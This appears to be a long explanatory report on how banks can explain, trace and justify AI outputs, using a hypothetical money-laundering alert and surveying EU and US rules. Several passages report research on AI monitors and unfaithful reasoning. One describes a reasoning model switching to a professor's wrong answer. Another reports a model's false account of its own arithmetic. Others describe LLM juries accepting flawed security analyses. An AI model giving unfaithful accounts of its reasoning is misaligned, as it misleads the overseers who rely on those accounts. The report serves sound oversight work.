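The researcher chooses F, the measure of behaviour, and this choice can reverse the ranking of components. Suppose restoring one component raises the probability of "close" from 2% to 10% on one file, and restoring another raises it from 50% to 65% on a different file. The second component appears more important in percentage points, with a rise of 15 against 8. The first appears more important in odds, which rise more than fivefold for it and less than twofold for the second. An unnatural altered prompt can also produce large effects that don't occur in ordinary use.

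Peer review doesn't always resolve such matters. Lan and colleagues describe two reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A later paper found both partly right, but their methods meant the results couldn't be compared directly. Lan and colleagues recommend basic checks, such as testing on all the data instead of selected examples, repeating the analysis on random networks and confirming correlations by intervention. They also propose a public platform for posting replications and failed attempts, and a system that records which experiments each claim depends on. The field does not yet have an agreed standard that an auditor could apply.

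Researchers outside Anthropic can repeat some of the work. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the graph method to a mechanism that is already known, so the graph can be checked against it. Anthropic has published its training code for NLAs, along with trained NLAs for several open models. Outsiders can use these to examine the method, but they can't repeat the analyses of Claude Opus 4.6, because its weights are not public.

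### What access the methods require

The bank would face the same barrier. Most of these methods need more than the text that a model returns:

| Task | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Change the file and compare the outputs | Ordinary access to the model |
| Identify active features | Activations, and a sparse autoencoder trained for that model |
| Draw an attribution graph | The weights and a trained transcoder |
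| Suppress or exchange features | Control over the activations during a run |
| Decode activations into text | Activations and an NLA, which starts as two copies of the model |
| Trace unusual behaviour to its origin | The training data |

A bank that rents a hosted model sends a prompt to the provider's servers and receives text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens. The activations exist only on those servers, and providers of closed models don't share the weights. The bank can still edit a file and run it again, but it can't do anything else in the table unless the provider offers a special arrangement. It could ask the provider to analyze the March recommendation, but without access to the model, neither the officer nor her auditor could repeat the analysis. They would have to trust the provider's choice of features, measures and examples.

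Running an open model removes this obstacle. The bank could recompute the activations from a stored prompt if it had kept the same weights and software, and it could use any autoencoders already trained for that model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an NLA seems to work on differently trained versions of the same base model, though they didn't study this carefully. The bank would still need specialists to carry out the interventions, and their findings would apply to the open model, not to a hosted one the bank had used in March.

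## Why one kind of account does not replace another

Any of the three accounts can be complete while another is missing, though one often helps produce another. For example, a stored prompt lets an analyst rerun a file, and a map of the computation may suggest which change to try.

### Provenance and mechanism

Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, trained two small networks of different designs to turn four numbers (a, b, c, d), each from 0 to 15, into an answer from 0 to 7. Each network has to compute two internal states on the way, z₂ and z₃:

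z₂ = (a + b + c) mod 16

z₃ = (5 × z₂ + d) mod 16

answer = z₃ mod 8

Here "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. Belay ran the input (1, 1, 2, 1) normally, then ran it again and replaced z₂ with a value 8 higher:

| | Normal run | Altered run |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 1, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 2, 1) |
| z₂ | 4 | 12 |
| z₃ | 21 mod 16 = 5 | 61 mod 16 = 13 |
| Answer | 5 mod 8 = 5 | 13 mod 8 = 5 |

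This works for every input. Raising z₂ by 8 raises 5 × z₂ by 40, which shifts z₃ by 8, and the last step removes that difference.

An ordinary log of the prompt, the settings and the answer would be identical for both runs. The bank's run record has the same gap, but the experiment exaggerates it, because these two runs differed only through Belay's intervention and a bank that had kept the prompt and the weights could normally recompute the model's internal states. The bank would still have to find out which states mattered, which no log records.

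Belay addresses this by recording the state and marking the text with it. Trusted software records z₂ and z₃ as the network uses them and stores each in a "receipt" protected by a keyed code. The verified z₂ then influences the wording of a short report. At each of 24 places, the text generator chooses among eight interchangeable words, such as "record", "calculation" and "summary", and the state makes four of them slightly more likely. Both runs use the same random draws, so any difference in wording comes from the state. A detector compares eight reports per run with the patterns for all 16 possible states. For each of the two designs, it identified the correct state for both runs in all 128 pairs of a public test and all 128 pairs of a sealed test.

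These perfect scores depend on states that Belay built in by training the networks to produce z₂ and z₃ and giving them no other route to the answer. He also trained three transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the answers alone, and all three solved the task perfectly. In one of them, he tested 20 places with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from the activations. No probe met his criteria. The best one identified z₂ in 23.8% of cases, above the 6.25% expected by chance but below the required 70%.

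The probes did no better than chance at telling apart states such as 4 and 12. Both leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 8, and the answer depends only on that remainder, so nothing in the training required the network to distinguish them. Belay leaves open whether the network had a usable state, since it may have stored one in a form these probes can't read. In a model that summarises bank files, researchers would first have to work out what the relevant states are. Belay also concedes that a separate protected record of the state is simpler and stronger than a pattern in the text, wherever somebody can store one.

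The same networks show that knowing a mechanism doesn't establish provenance. Everyone knows the formula they compute, but an auditor who learns only that z₂ was 4 can narrow the input only to 4,096 of the 65,536 possibilities, and she can't tell when the run took place or who started it. Belay therefore uses two kinds of receipt. An "abstract" receipt records only the value of the state, so it matches any run that passes through that state. An "exact" receipt identifies one event in one run. Without a run record, the auditor couldn't establish that the officer had approved the March summary, even if she understood the bank's model perfectly.

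### Provenance and explanation

Developers of systems with several AI agents often have a full log of a failure and still don't know what caused it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing such failures, defines a log that holds the input, output and acting agent for every step. Finding the agent and step responsible for the failure is a separate task that starts from this log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) describes this task as subtle and laborious for people, and tests three ways of giving it to a language model. The model either reads the whole log at once, goes through it step by step until it finds a mistake, or narrows the log by repeatedly deciding which half contains the mistake.

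Suppose one agent had run the sender search that returned a false match, another had written the summary, and a third had made the recommendation. The log would record every step, but an analyst couldn't tell from it whether the fault lay in the query, which should have used account numbers, in the search tool, or in the last agent, which could have checked the match. An explanation has to identify a step that would have changed the outcome if it had gone differently, and the log records only what happened. To find that step, the analyst has to correct one output at a time and rerun everything after it.

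An explanation can also exist without a record. Suppose a counterfactual test shows that the model usually recommends escalating once last spring's payments are removed from the file. That is a good explanation of how this model treats this file. But if nobody logged which version of the model was used in March, the analyst can't show that this explanation applies to the March recommendation, because an earlier version might have relied on the familiar senders instead. The test also can't show whether the officer opened the file before she approved the summary.

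### Explanation and mechanism

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a simple explanation for a behaviour but no mechanism. They gave DeepSeek-14B, a small open reasoning model, 398 multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence in which a Stanford professor endorsed a wrong option. In 48 cases, the model answered correctly without the sentence and chose the professor's option with it.

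When asked about Pope Urban II's discussion of Jerusalem, the model correctly chose pilgrimages, but it switched to the reconstruction of trade routes when a professor favoured that answer. It didn't switch when the user gave the same wrong answer as a personal belief, so the appeal to authority seems to explain the change.

To find where in the network the professor's influence acted, the researchers copied activations from the run without the professor into the run with him. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct answer returned:

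R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

Here m is the margin by which the model favours the correct option over the professor's. If m is 4 without the professor, −2 with him and 1 after the copying, then R is 3/6, so the copying restored half of the lost margin. A part of the network that carried the professor's influence should restore more of the margin in cases where the answer had switched than in similar cases where it hadn't.

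Only one of seven analyses, an exploratory search over layers and token positions, found such a difference. It disappeared when the researchers retested the chosen positions, including on cases they hadn't used to choose them. The influence may be spread across the network, or it may come from a compact mechanism that the methods are too weak to find. Li, Ma and colleagues also warn that R is an imperfect measure, partly because they cut it off at 0 and 1.

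Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, although the model's own explanation of its method was false. But Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that even a full mechanism, once published, wouldn't serve as an explanation for the person affected. If a lender disclosed its source code, weights, training data and raw attribution scores, a rejected applicant still wouldn't know what to do next. Even lawyers were unsure what to make of texts in which software had highlighted the most influential passages, because they are used to working with facts and chains of argument.

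An expert could use the disclosed model to find a counterfactual explanation, but would have to choose a contrast the applicant cares about.

### Evidence for one property and claims about another

Vendors and researchers may describe a model as "transparent" because it writes out its reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues divide what this could mean into four properties, each of which needs its own evidence:

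- Reasoning visibility: somebody can read the trace.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: the trace reflects the computation that produced the output.
- Behavioural monitorability: a particular monitor, human or automated, can detect a particular problem more accurately than a simple baseline.
- Mechanistic localizability: researchers can find a compact part of the network where an intervention changes the behaviour predictably.

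A monitor could detect the professor's influence, although nobody could localise it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 received the question, the trace, the final answer and the answer key, and correctly sorted 22 cases into 11 where the answer had switched and 11 where it hadn't. However, a rule that ignored the trace and checked the answer against the key would also have scored 22 out of 22, because every switched answer was wrong and every other answer was right. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval extends down to 84.6%, and the researchers had selected the cases using an earlier patching analysis.

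In their other case study, the researchers had internal evidence but an unsuccessful monitor. DeepSeek-14B examined pieces of code for security flaws. The researchers trained a probe to detect, from the activations, whether the model's text identified a flaw. They then replaced each activation's component along the probe's direction with its average value. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions.

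The evidence that the model uses this direction is weak. Software could read both verdicts in only 36 of the 59 cases, and the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold. The intervention also removed the mention of a flaw in 13 of the 27 cases that had one (p = 0.034), but the researchers didn't correct either p-value for multiple tests.

A jury of three OpenAI models then rated each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors saw the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. Their majority ratings matched the human labels in 42% of cases, whereas always choosing "correct" would have matched 53%. They rated 12 of the 16 incorrect analyses as correct or partially correct. In one of these, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters inside a string could cause a memory overflow. The jury accepted this, but the functions that measure and copy the string stop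 at the same null character, so the overflow can't occur that way.

The researchers deliberately included many cases that their monitor had got wrong, so the 42% is not an ordinary error rate. When they asked the jury only whether an analysis was correct, it scored 66%, and its lead over the baseline could be due to chance. An unfaithful trace can't explain the jury's failure, because comparing an analysis with a reference answer requires knowledge of code, whatever produced the analysis. Two human reviewers with the same material agreed with each other moderately well. If a bank's reviewers miss bad summaries, the bank should check whether they understand the subject before concluding that the model's stated reasons are unfaithful.

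To keep such claims apart, Li, Ma and colleagues propose that researchers attach a "licensing statement" to each one. "Licensing" here means that the evidence permits a conclusion. The statement names the property claimed, the material examined and every link between the model and the conclusion. Each link is supported by a test, unsupported after a test, or assumed. A conclusion is licensed if tests support all the links it needs, conditionally licensed if some are assumed but none is unsupported, and not licensed if any is unsupported.

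Their example is a university that wants to know whether a tutoring assistant gives in to false claims of authority:

| Link | Status | Conclusion that needs it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation to trace | Tested, unsupported | The trace shows students how the model reached its answer | Not licensed |
| Trace to answer | Assumed | The answer is based on the stated reasoning | Conditionally licensed |
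| Trace and answer to monitor | Tested, supported | The monitor can flag swayed answers in similar cases | Licensed |

In 73% of the selected cases, the trace mentioned the professor. That doesn't support the link from computation to trace, because a model can mention an influence without describing how that influence acted. "Unsupported" also covers inconclusive results, so the table doesn't show that the traces are false. The conclusion that is supported doesn't extend far beyond the experiment, because the monitor had an answer key, which a bank doesn't have when an alert arrives.

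### Justification

None of this shows whether an output is right, which depends on grounds such as the invoices for the nine payments, however the model reached its recommendation. Górski makes the point with a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how somebody came to a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the case they can make for it. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not an account of what happened in her brain. Górski thinks a lender owes its applicants something similar.

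A true explanation of a decision may do nothing to justify it. *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a 2022 panel, includes an example from Boris Babic of the University of Toronto. A judge denies a prisoner parole, and the court clerk says the reason was the prisoner's orange shirt. Babic uses the example to criticise explanations that software fits to a decision afterwards. But even if the clerk were right about the judge's reason, the shirt would not justify denying parole.

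Justification can't replace explanation either. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, a lender could have justified the rejection by citing the applicant's debt, and every statement in that justification might have been true. The applicant would still have needed a counterfactual test to discover the unequal treatment. Górski objects to offering technical explanations as the whole answer, but he accepts that they can help here, since an applicant who learns that a model discriminates by age can use this in court.

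*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) applies "justification" to the use of a model as a whole, for everyone it may affect. Epistemic justification concerns whether the outputs are reliable, and moral justification concerns matters such as fairness and legitimacy. An unreliable model will almost inevitably lack both. Invoices that justify closing one alert can't justify using the model to screen thousands of customers.

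### Tested reliability or known mechanism

One view is that thorough testing is enough for that larger decision. Patients take prescription drugs without understanding the biochemistry because they trust the regulatory process. Babic used this comparison on the Schwartz Reisman Institute panel, and he and Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard University agreed that people overvalue mechanistic explanations. Doctors and patients mostly want to know that somebody has tested a model adequately and that it behaves reliably.

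*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defends a philosophical view called computational reliabilism, which *Grounds for trust* (2019) had applied to computer simulations. On this view, a person is justified in believing an output if it comes from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that tends to produce true outputs. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), the reasons this provides are defeasible, so new evidence can override them. For example, the compliance officer may rely on a well-tested model's recommendation until she notices that two of the nine senders are new.

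Durán's main argument is that an algorithm's inner workings can't justify its output, because they only show how the algorithm arrived at it. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort ID photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal", and reported an accuracy of about 95%. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found some real pattern in the original photographs. Yet nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of their face, and listing the functions that produced the label would not change that.

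The example also shows that a high test score isn't enough to establish reliability. Durán looks for several kinds of evidence, including technical performance, sound scientific practice and scrutiny by other experts. He acknowledges in a footnote that a defender of transparency could ask whether the network used anything scientifically relevant in the photographs. If it didn't, that would be a reason to reject its outputs, so knowledge of the mechanism can undermine a justification even if it can't provide one.

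Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety requires knowledge of a model's internal mechanisms, because nobody can test every possible input. Their main example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on it. A similar weakness in an airport weapons scanner could be deadly. They say that ordinary reliability testing couldn't have predicted this error, and that highlighting the label as the influential part of the image doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond to both pictures and written words, which made the error easy to explain and to predict in new images.

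If a bank tests a model on 3,000 past alerts and finds no serious errors, it can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below about 1 in 1,000, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. But this holds only for alerts that resemble the tested ones, and the bank has particular reason to worry about other alerts because money launderers change their methods to avoid detection.

Critics doubt that anybody can understand a large model well enough to help. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers look for patterns that recur across many parameters and needn't examine each one. In an image model called InceptionV1, a group of neurons that detects curves involves more than 50,000 parameters, but researchers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. They then built a replacement by setting its weights by hand, and it responded much as the original did. Another objection is that companies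 release models faster than anyone can study them. Kästner and Crook answer that findings may carry over to similar models, and that a requirement that takes time to meet would give political institutions time to react.

Detecting curves is much simpler than making a recommendation about a customer, though, and the seven failed analyses of the professor's influence show how hard it can be to localise even a simple behaviour. The CLIP case is also weaker than it first appears, because anyone who suspects the problem can confirm it with a pen, some paper and an apple. Researchers knew which inputs to test because they understood the mechanism. That is valuable, but they still needed the tests to know how often the model failed. Kästner and Crook accept that mechanism is sometimes irrelevant, that studying it may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high, and that it can't be used to precisely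 predict a model's effects in every social setting.

For routine alerts, the bank gains more from testing the model on cases with known outcomes than from waiting for an explanation of how the model computes its outputs. If specialists can examine the model, their findings are most useful for designing tests of unusual alerts. The comparison with drugs is limited because a drug keeps the same composition from year to year, while a provider can replace a hosted model at any time. The auditor can therefore apply the bank's test results to the March recommendation only if its run record shows that the tested version produced it.

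## What financial and data rules ask a compliance officer to explain and keep

An auditor can ask the officer to defend the March decision, but the law determines how much the bank must be able to show. The bank's payments are in euros, so European rules apply to it first, and a branch in the United States would make it subject to American rules too. Most of these rules concern records, human review or the reasons given to customers. Some of the documents banks discuss most aren't binding.

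### Anti-money-laundering records

The rules most relevant to the March alert barely mention AI. Under the EU directive now in force, a bank keeps its customer checks and transaction records for five years after the relationship ends. Regulation 2024/1624 replaces these rules from 10 July 2027 and will also require a bank to record how it assessed potentially suspicious activity, including the information it considered and the result, even if it reports nothing to the authorities. This duty came too late for the March alert but would apply to a similar one in 2028. If the officer had read only the six sentences, an accurate record would have to show that.

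Such a record contains provenance (the information she had) and justification (why the activity seemed innocent). It needn't explain why the model recommended closing the alert.

The same regulation allows banks to use AI in customer checks but requires meaningful human intervention in any decision to refuse or end a customer relationship. The customer may ask for an explanation and challenge the decision. Reports of suspicious activity are an exception, because a bank must not tell a customer that it has filed one. The officer may therefore have to give her supervisor an explanation that she must withhold from the wholesaler.

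American law requires less when a bank closes an alert without reporting it. A bank that reports suspicious activity must keep the report and its supporting documents for five years. But in October 2025 the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, FinCEN, and the federal bank regulators stated that no rule requires a bank to document a decision not to report.

European banks also have to delete personal data once the retention period ends, unless another law requires them to keep it. The bank must therefore eventually destroy a run record that contains fourteen months of a customer's transactions.

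### US guidance on bank models

US supervisors judged banks' models against a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced it. SR 26-2 also replaced SR 21-8, a 2021 statement about models that support anti-money-laundering work. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

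The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The guidance covers only models, which it defines as complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The system that scores the bank's alerts for an investigator's attention probably meets this definition. The rule that looks for repeated payments just under €10,000 doesn't, because it applies no such theory. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so the language model that wrote the six sentences is also out of scope. Under the footnote, the bank's own risk managers choose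 suitable controls for such tools.

For the models they do cover, the agencies recommend checking the design, comparing outputs with real outcomes and monitoring performance over time. They mention interpretability measures once, saying these may be more practical for some models than evaluating the theory behind them. Benchmarking against other models is another option. The agencies accept that a supplier may withhold its code and data, but they still expect the bank to learn about the product's design and test its performance. All of this gives evidence of how a model performs over many cases but doesn't explain any particular output.

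The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies would issue a request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". They don't appear to have done so by late November 2026. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports a request from the FDIC alone, separate from the joint inquiry into model risk, about how the agency should examine banks' information technology, including their responses to AI threats.

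### What OCC examiners may look for

On 4 November 2026 the OCC addressed generative and agentic AI in a separate document for its examiners. The OCC (2026) calls AI "Super Intelligence" there, in line with an executive order of that autumn. The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. By this standard, a simple program that can start payments may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

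Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes the OCC's framework as the first AI-specific one from a federal bank regulator and notes its permissive wording, such as what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC tells examiners that banks needn't assess themselves against it.

Even so, the framework gives a bank some idea of the questions to expect. One factor in its risk ratings is explainability, which Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) defines as whether an output can be traced to a rationale that meets legal duties such as giving reasons for refusing credit. The word "traced" is unfortunate because an examiner who wanted provenance might accept a stored self-explanation, but a refused applicant needs the actual reason.

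The framework has four illustrative risk tiers. Real-time credit decisions are in the highest and AI-assisted underwriting is in the next. The lowest is for tools that people fully control and that handle no sensitive data. An officer approves the result of an alert summary, but the summary contains sensitive data, so it would probably rank above the lowest tier.

National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, a law firm's analysis, explains that a human reviewer may need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject an output, and that a high volume of approvals can undermine the review. An examiner could reasonably ask about the officer's two-minute approval in March. The same analysis advises banks to keep enough evidence to reconstruct important outputs, including inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals and system changes. That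 list is the law firm's advice, but National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* also lists records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions among the framework's own considerations.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that a bank may need to govern the data that prompts, outputs and logs generate, as well as the data it puts into the system. If a bank logs its prompts in full, it copies any customer financial details they contain into another database, and must decide who can read that database and for how long.

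Other examiners are asking similar questions. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026) carries a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the three federal regulators have asked banks whether they can clearly track and audit the decisions of AI agents. The regulators declined to comment. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use.

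### Securities brokers

A bank with a US brokerage business also has to deal with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that oversees securities brokers. FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of its 2026 oversight report, identifies summarising and extracting information as the most common use of generative AI among its members. It suggests that firms monitor prompts and outputs, which "may include" storing logs, tracking which model version was used and having people review outputs. These suggestions closely match a run record, but they are practices to consider and add no recordkeeping rule.

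The underlying rules are binding. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a firm to have a reasonably designed system for supervising its business, whatever technology it uses. Federal securities rules also require brokers to keep their business communications for at least three years, so they must keep a client email drafted by a model just as they would one written by an employee. These rules don't require a firm to keep the model's activations or find out why it produced a particular wording.

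FINRA also warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain. It suggests tracking agents' actions, limiting what they may do and deciding where a person must step in. The 2026 report is still the edition to consult. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) dates the FINRA report's release to 9 December 2025, so the next annual edition should appear around the end of 2026.

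### Reasons for refusing credit

Lending law comes much closer to requiring an explanation. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must give a consumer the specific reasons or disclose the right to request them. Saying only that the applicant fell short of the required score or the lender's internal standards isn't enough.

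The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to be factors it actually considered, and a lender that uses a credit score can't leave out a principal reason. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how long would have been enough.

It also leaves lenders some choice in how to find the principal reasons. The commentary gives two acceptable methods for credit scores that award points for each factor. One compares the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed, and the other with the average for all applicants. In an invented example, the two methods disagree:

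| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 5 | 35 | 15 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 25 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 18 | 3 | 20 | 5 |

The first method gives length of residence as the main reason, and the second gives income. Both are correct explanations of the score because the methods make different comparisons. A letter that lists several reasons hides most of this difference, but an applicant who acts only on the first reason could work on the wrong problem.

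A language model doesn't assign points to each factor, so a lender that uses one has to find the reasons for its decision another way. Copying the model's self-explanation into the letter would be risky because the explanation could omit the factor that changed the decision, as in the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues. A counterfactual test would give the lender better evidence.

The duty is still in force. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 stressing that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. It withdrew dozens of older guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty comes from the Act and the regulation. Its November 2025 proposal to amend Regulation B concerned other provisions, mainly those on discrimination. A year later, Legal 500 was still advising lenders to document AI systems well enough to explain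 their refusals. Lenders must also keep consumer applications and the related notices for 25 months.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, reserves most of its duties on logging, oversight and explanation for "high-risk" systems. A system that summarizes anti-money-laundering alerts almost certainly isn't high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk purposes, and its finance entries cover assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. The creditworthiness entry expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

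Another entry covers certain systems that law-enforcement authorities use, or that others use on their behalf. A bank that monitors accounts to meet its own legal duties doesn't normally act on an authority's behalf. The Act's preamble excludes the administrative analysis of financial intelligence units, the public bodies that receive banks' reports, so it would be odd if a bank's earlier, less consequential summary counted.

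The answer could change if the bank used the same software for another purpose. If it also assessed whether the wholesaler's owner should get a personal loan, that use would be high-risk. For such a system, these provisions matter most:

- Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, interpret its output correctly, resist relying on it too much and override it.
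- Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation if a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects and, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

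The logs may contain less than an auditor needs. Article 12 prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. For credit scoring, it refers to events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system, but does not list the exact prompt or the model's version. The logs may also be gone if an auditor comes a year later, because the six-month minimum for keeping them will have passed. But banks have to keep them as part of the documentation that financial law already requires, which may mean keeping them longer.

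Under Article 86, the explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The system's role is a matter of provenance, because the bank has to know whether an officer used the score, overruled it or never looked at it. To give the main elements, the bank has to explain the decision itself, including any part a human played. Article 86 doesn't add a second right to an explanation where other EU law already provides one.

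None of these duties is urgent for the bank, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for the purposes in Annex III, including credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. A later date, 2 August 2028, applies to AI in regulated products such as machinery. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so lawyers may disagree about whether the postponement covers it.

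Consumer lending has an earlier deadline of 20 November 2026. From then, national laws based on the revised Consumer Credit Directive give borrowers a right to human intervention when a lender assesses their creditworthiness through automated processing of personal data. That right includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, and a review of the decision.

### The ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria

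Data protection law already gives people a binding right to an explanation, which the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract that would have cost about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-information company, found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions.

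The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain the result. The company had to give it in a concise and intelligible form, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

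That is a counterfactual explanation, and a company can produce one without knowing anything about a model's internal computation. But the words "actually applied" mean that a plausible explanation is not enough. So before a lender tells an applicant that €300 more in monthly income would have changed the outcome, it needs the run record of the decision to refuse her.

If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides. The Court held that national law can't exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

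The ruling has little direct effect on the March alert. The GDPR protects people, so the wholesaler can't rely on it if the wholesaler is a company. Its limits on automated decisions also apply only to those made without meaningful human involvement, and the officer approved this one, though her two-minute review might not count as meaningful. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held in 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A court might take a similar view here if the wholesaler were a sole trader and the officer always accepted the model's recommendation. Anti-money-laundering law would still limit what the bank could tell him.

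### "Reconstructibility"

International bodies have tried to describe good practice where the law sets no rules. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, consulted in 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI. It can recommend practices but can't impose them on a bank.

AEPROSER, a Spanish association for outsourced business services, proposed in its reply, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that the Board distinguish explainability from "reconstructibility". Reconstructibility is an institution's ability to recover the chain of evidence that links data, models and decisions to the people who oversaw them and those accountable for them. Both the term and the distinction are the association's, not the Board's.

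Reconstructibility is similar to provenance but covers more of the organisation. The March record identifies the officer who approved the recommendation, but not the executive who allowed the bank to use language models for alerts or the people who decided that one officer's approval was enough. A supervisor would also need those facts to establish who was responsible. AEPROSER argues that such gaps can get a bank into difficulty even when its model has worked properly and it has complied with every formal rule. The association also asked the Board for a case study of a disputed decision, to show how well the records withstand a challenge from a customer or a court.

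The association presents reconstructibility as a complement to explainability. In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) point out that current explanation methods can be inaccurate or unstable. The paper, from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, suggests that supervisors might accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank manages the risks adequately. When banks use such models to calculate their required capital, supervisors could restrict their use or set a minimum for the result. The paper gives its authors' views and is not binding.

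### Mechanistic understanding is not required

None of these rules requires a bank to understand a model mechanistically. The AI Act comes closest by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to document its general logic, algorithms and main design choices. But a provider can fully describe a network's design and training without having identified any feature inside it. Authorities may in some circumstances demand a high-risk system's source code, but only after other tests and documents have proved insufficient. For a language model, that code mostly specifies how to multiply and add the weights, and reveals little about what the network has learnt to do with a bank file.

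The US guidance treats interpretability measures as optional even for the models it covers. In the Austrian case, the Court found that giving the affected person a formula was not enough, so a technical description of a mechanism could also fail the legal test. A bank that rents a hosted model couldn't carry out the interventions needed to produce mechanistic evidence. Such evidence could still help a lender defend a disputed explanation, or find a discriminatory factor that it could then confirm with a counterfactual test.

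### The duties compared

In this table, "binding" means that a bank or broker within the rule's scope can break the law by failing to comply.

| Rule or document | What it asks for | Binding? | Account that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU anti-money-laundering regulation | A record of each assessment, even without a report; an explanation for customers the bank turns away | Yes, from July 2027 | Provenance and justification for the record; explanation for the customer |
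| US anti-money-laundering rules | Filed reports and their supporting documents | Yes, but not for alerts closed without a report | Provenance |
| SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve) | Validation and monitoring of statistical models, excluding generative AI | No | None of the three; tests of reliability |
| OCC examiner framework | Substantive human review and outputs that the bank can explain or trace | No | Provenance; explanation where a law requires reasons |
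| FINRA's 2026 report | Prompt and output logs, model versions, human review | No, though existing supervision and record rules are | Provenance |
| Regulation B | The specific, actual reasons for refusing credit | Yes | A short, faithful explanation |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 26 | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Yes, from December 2027 for credit scoring | Provenance |
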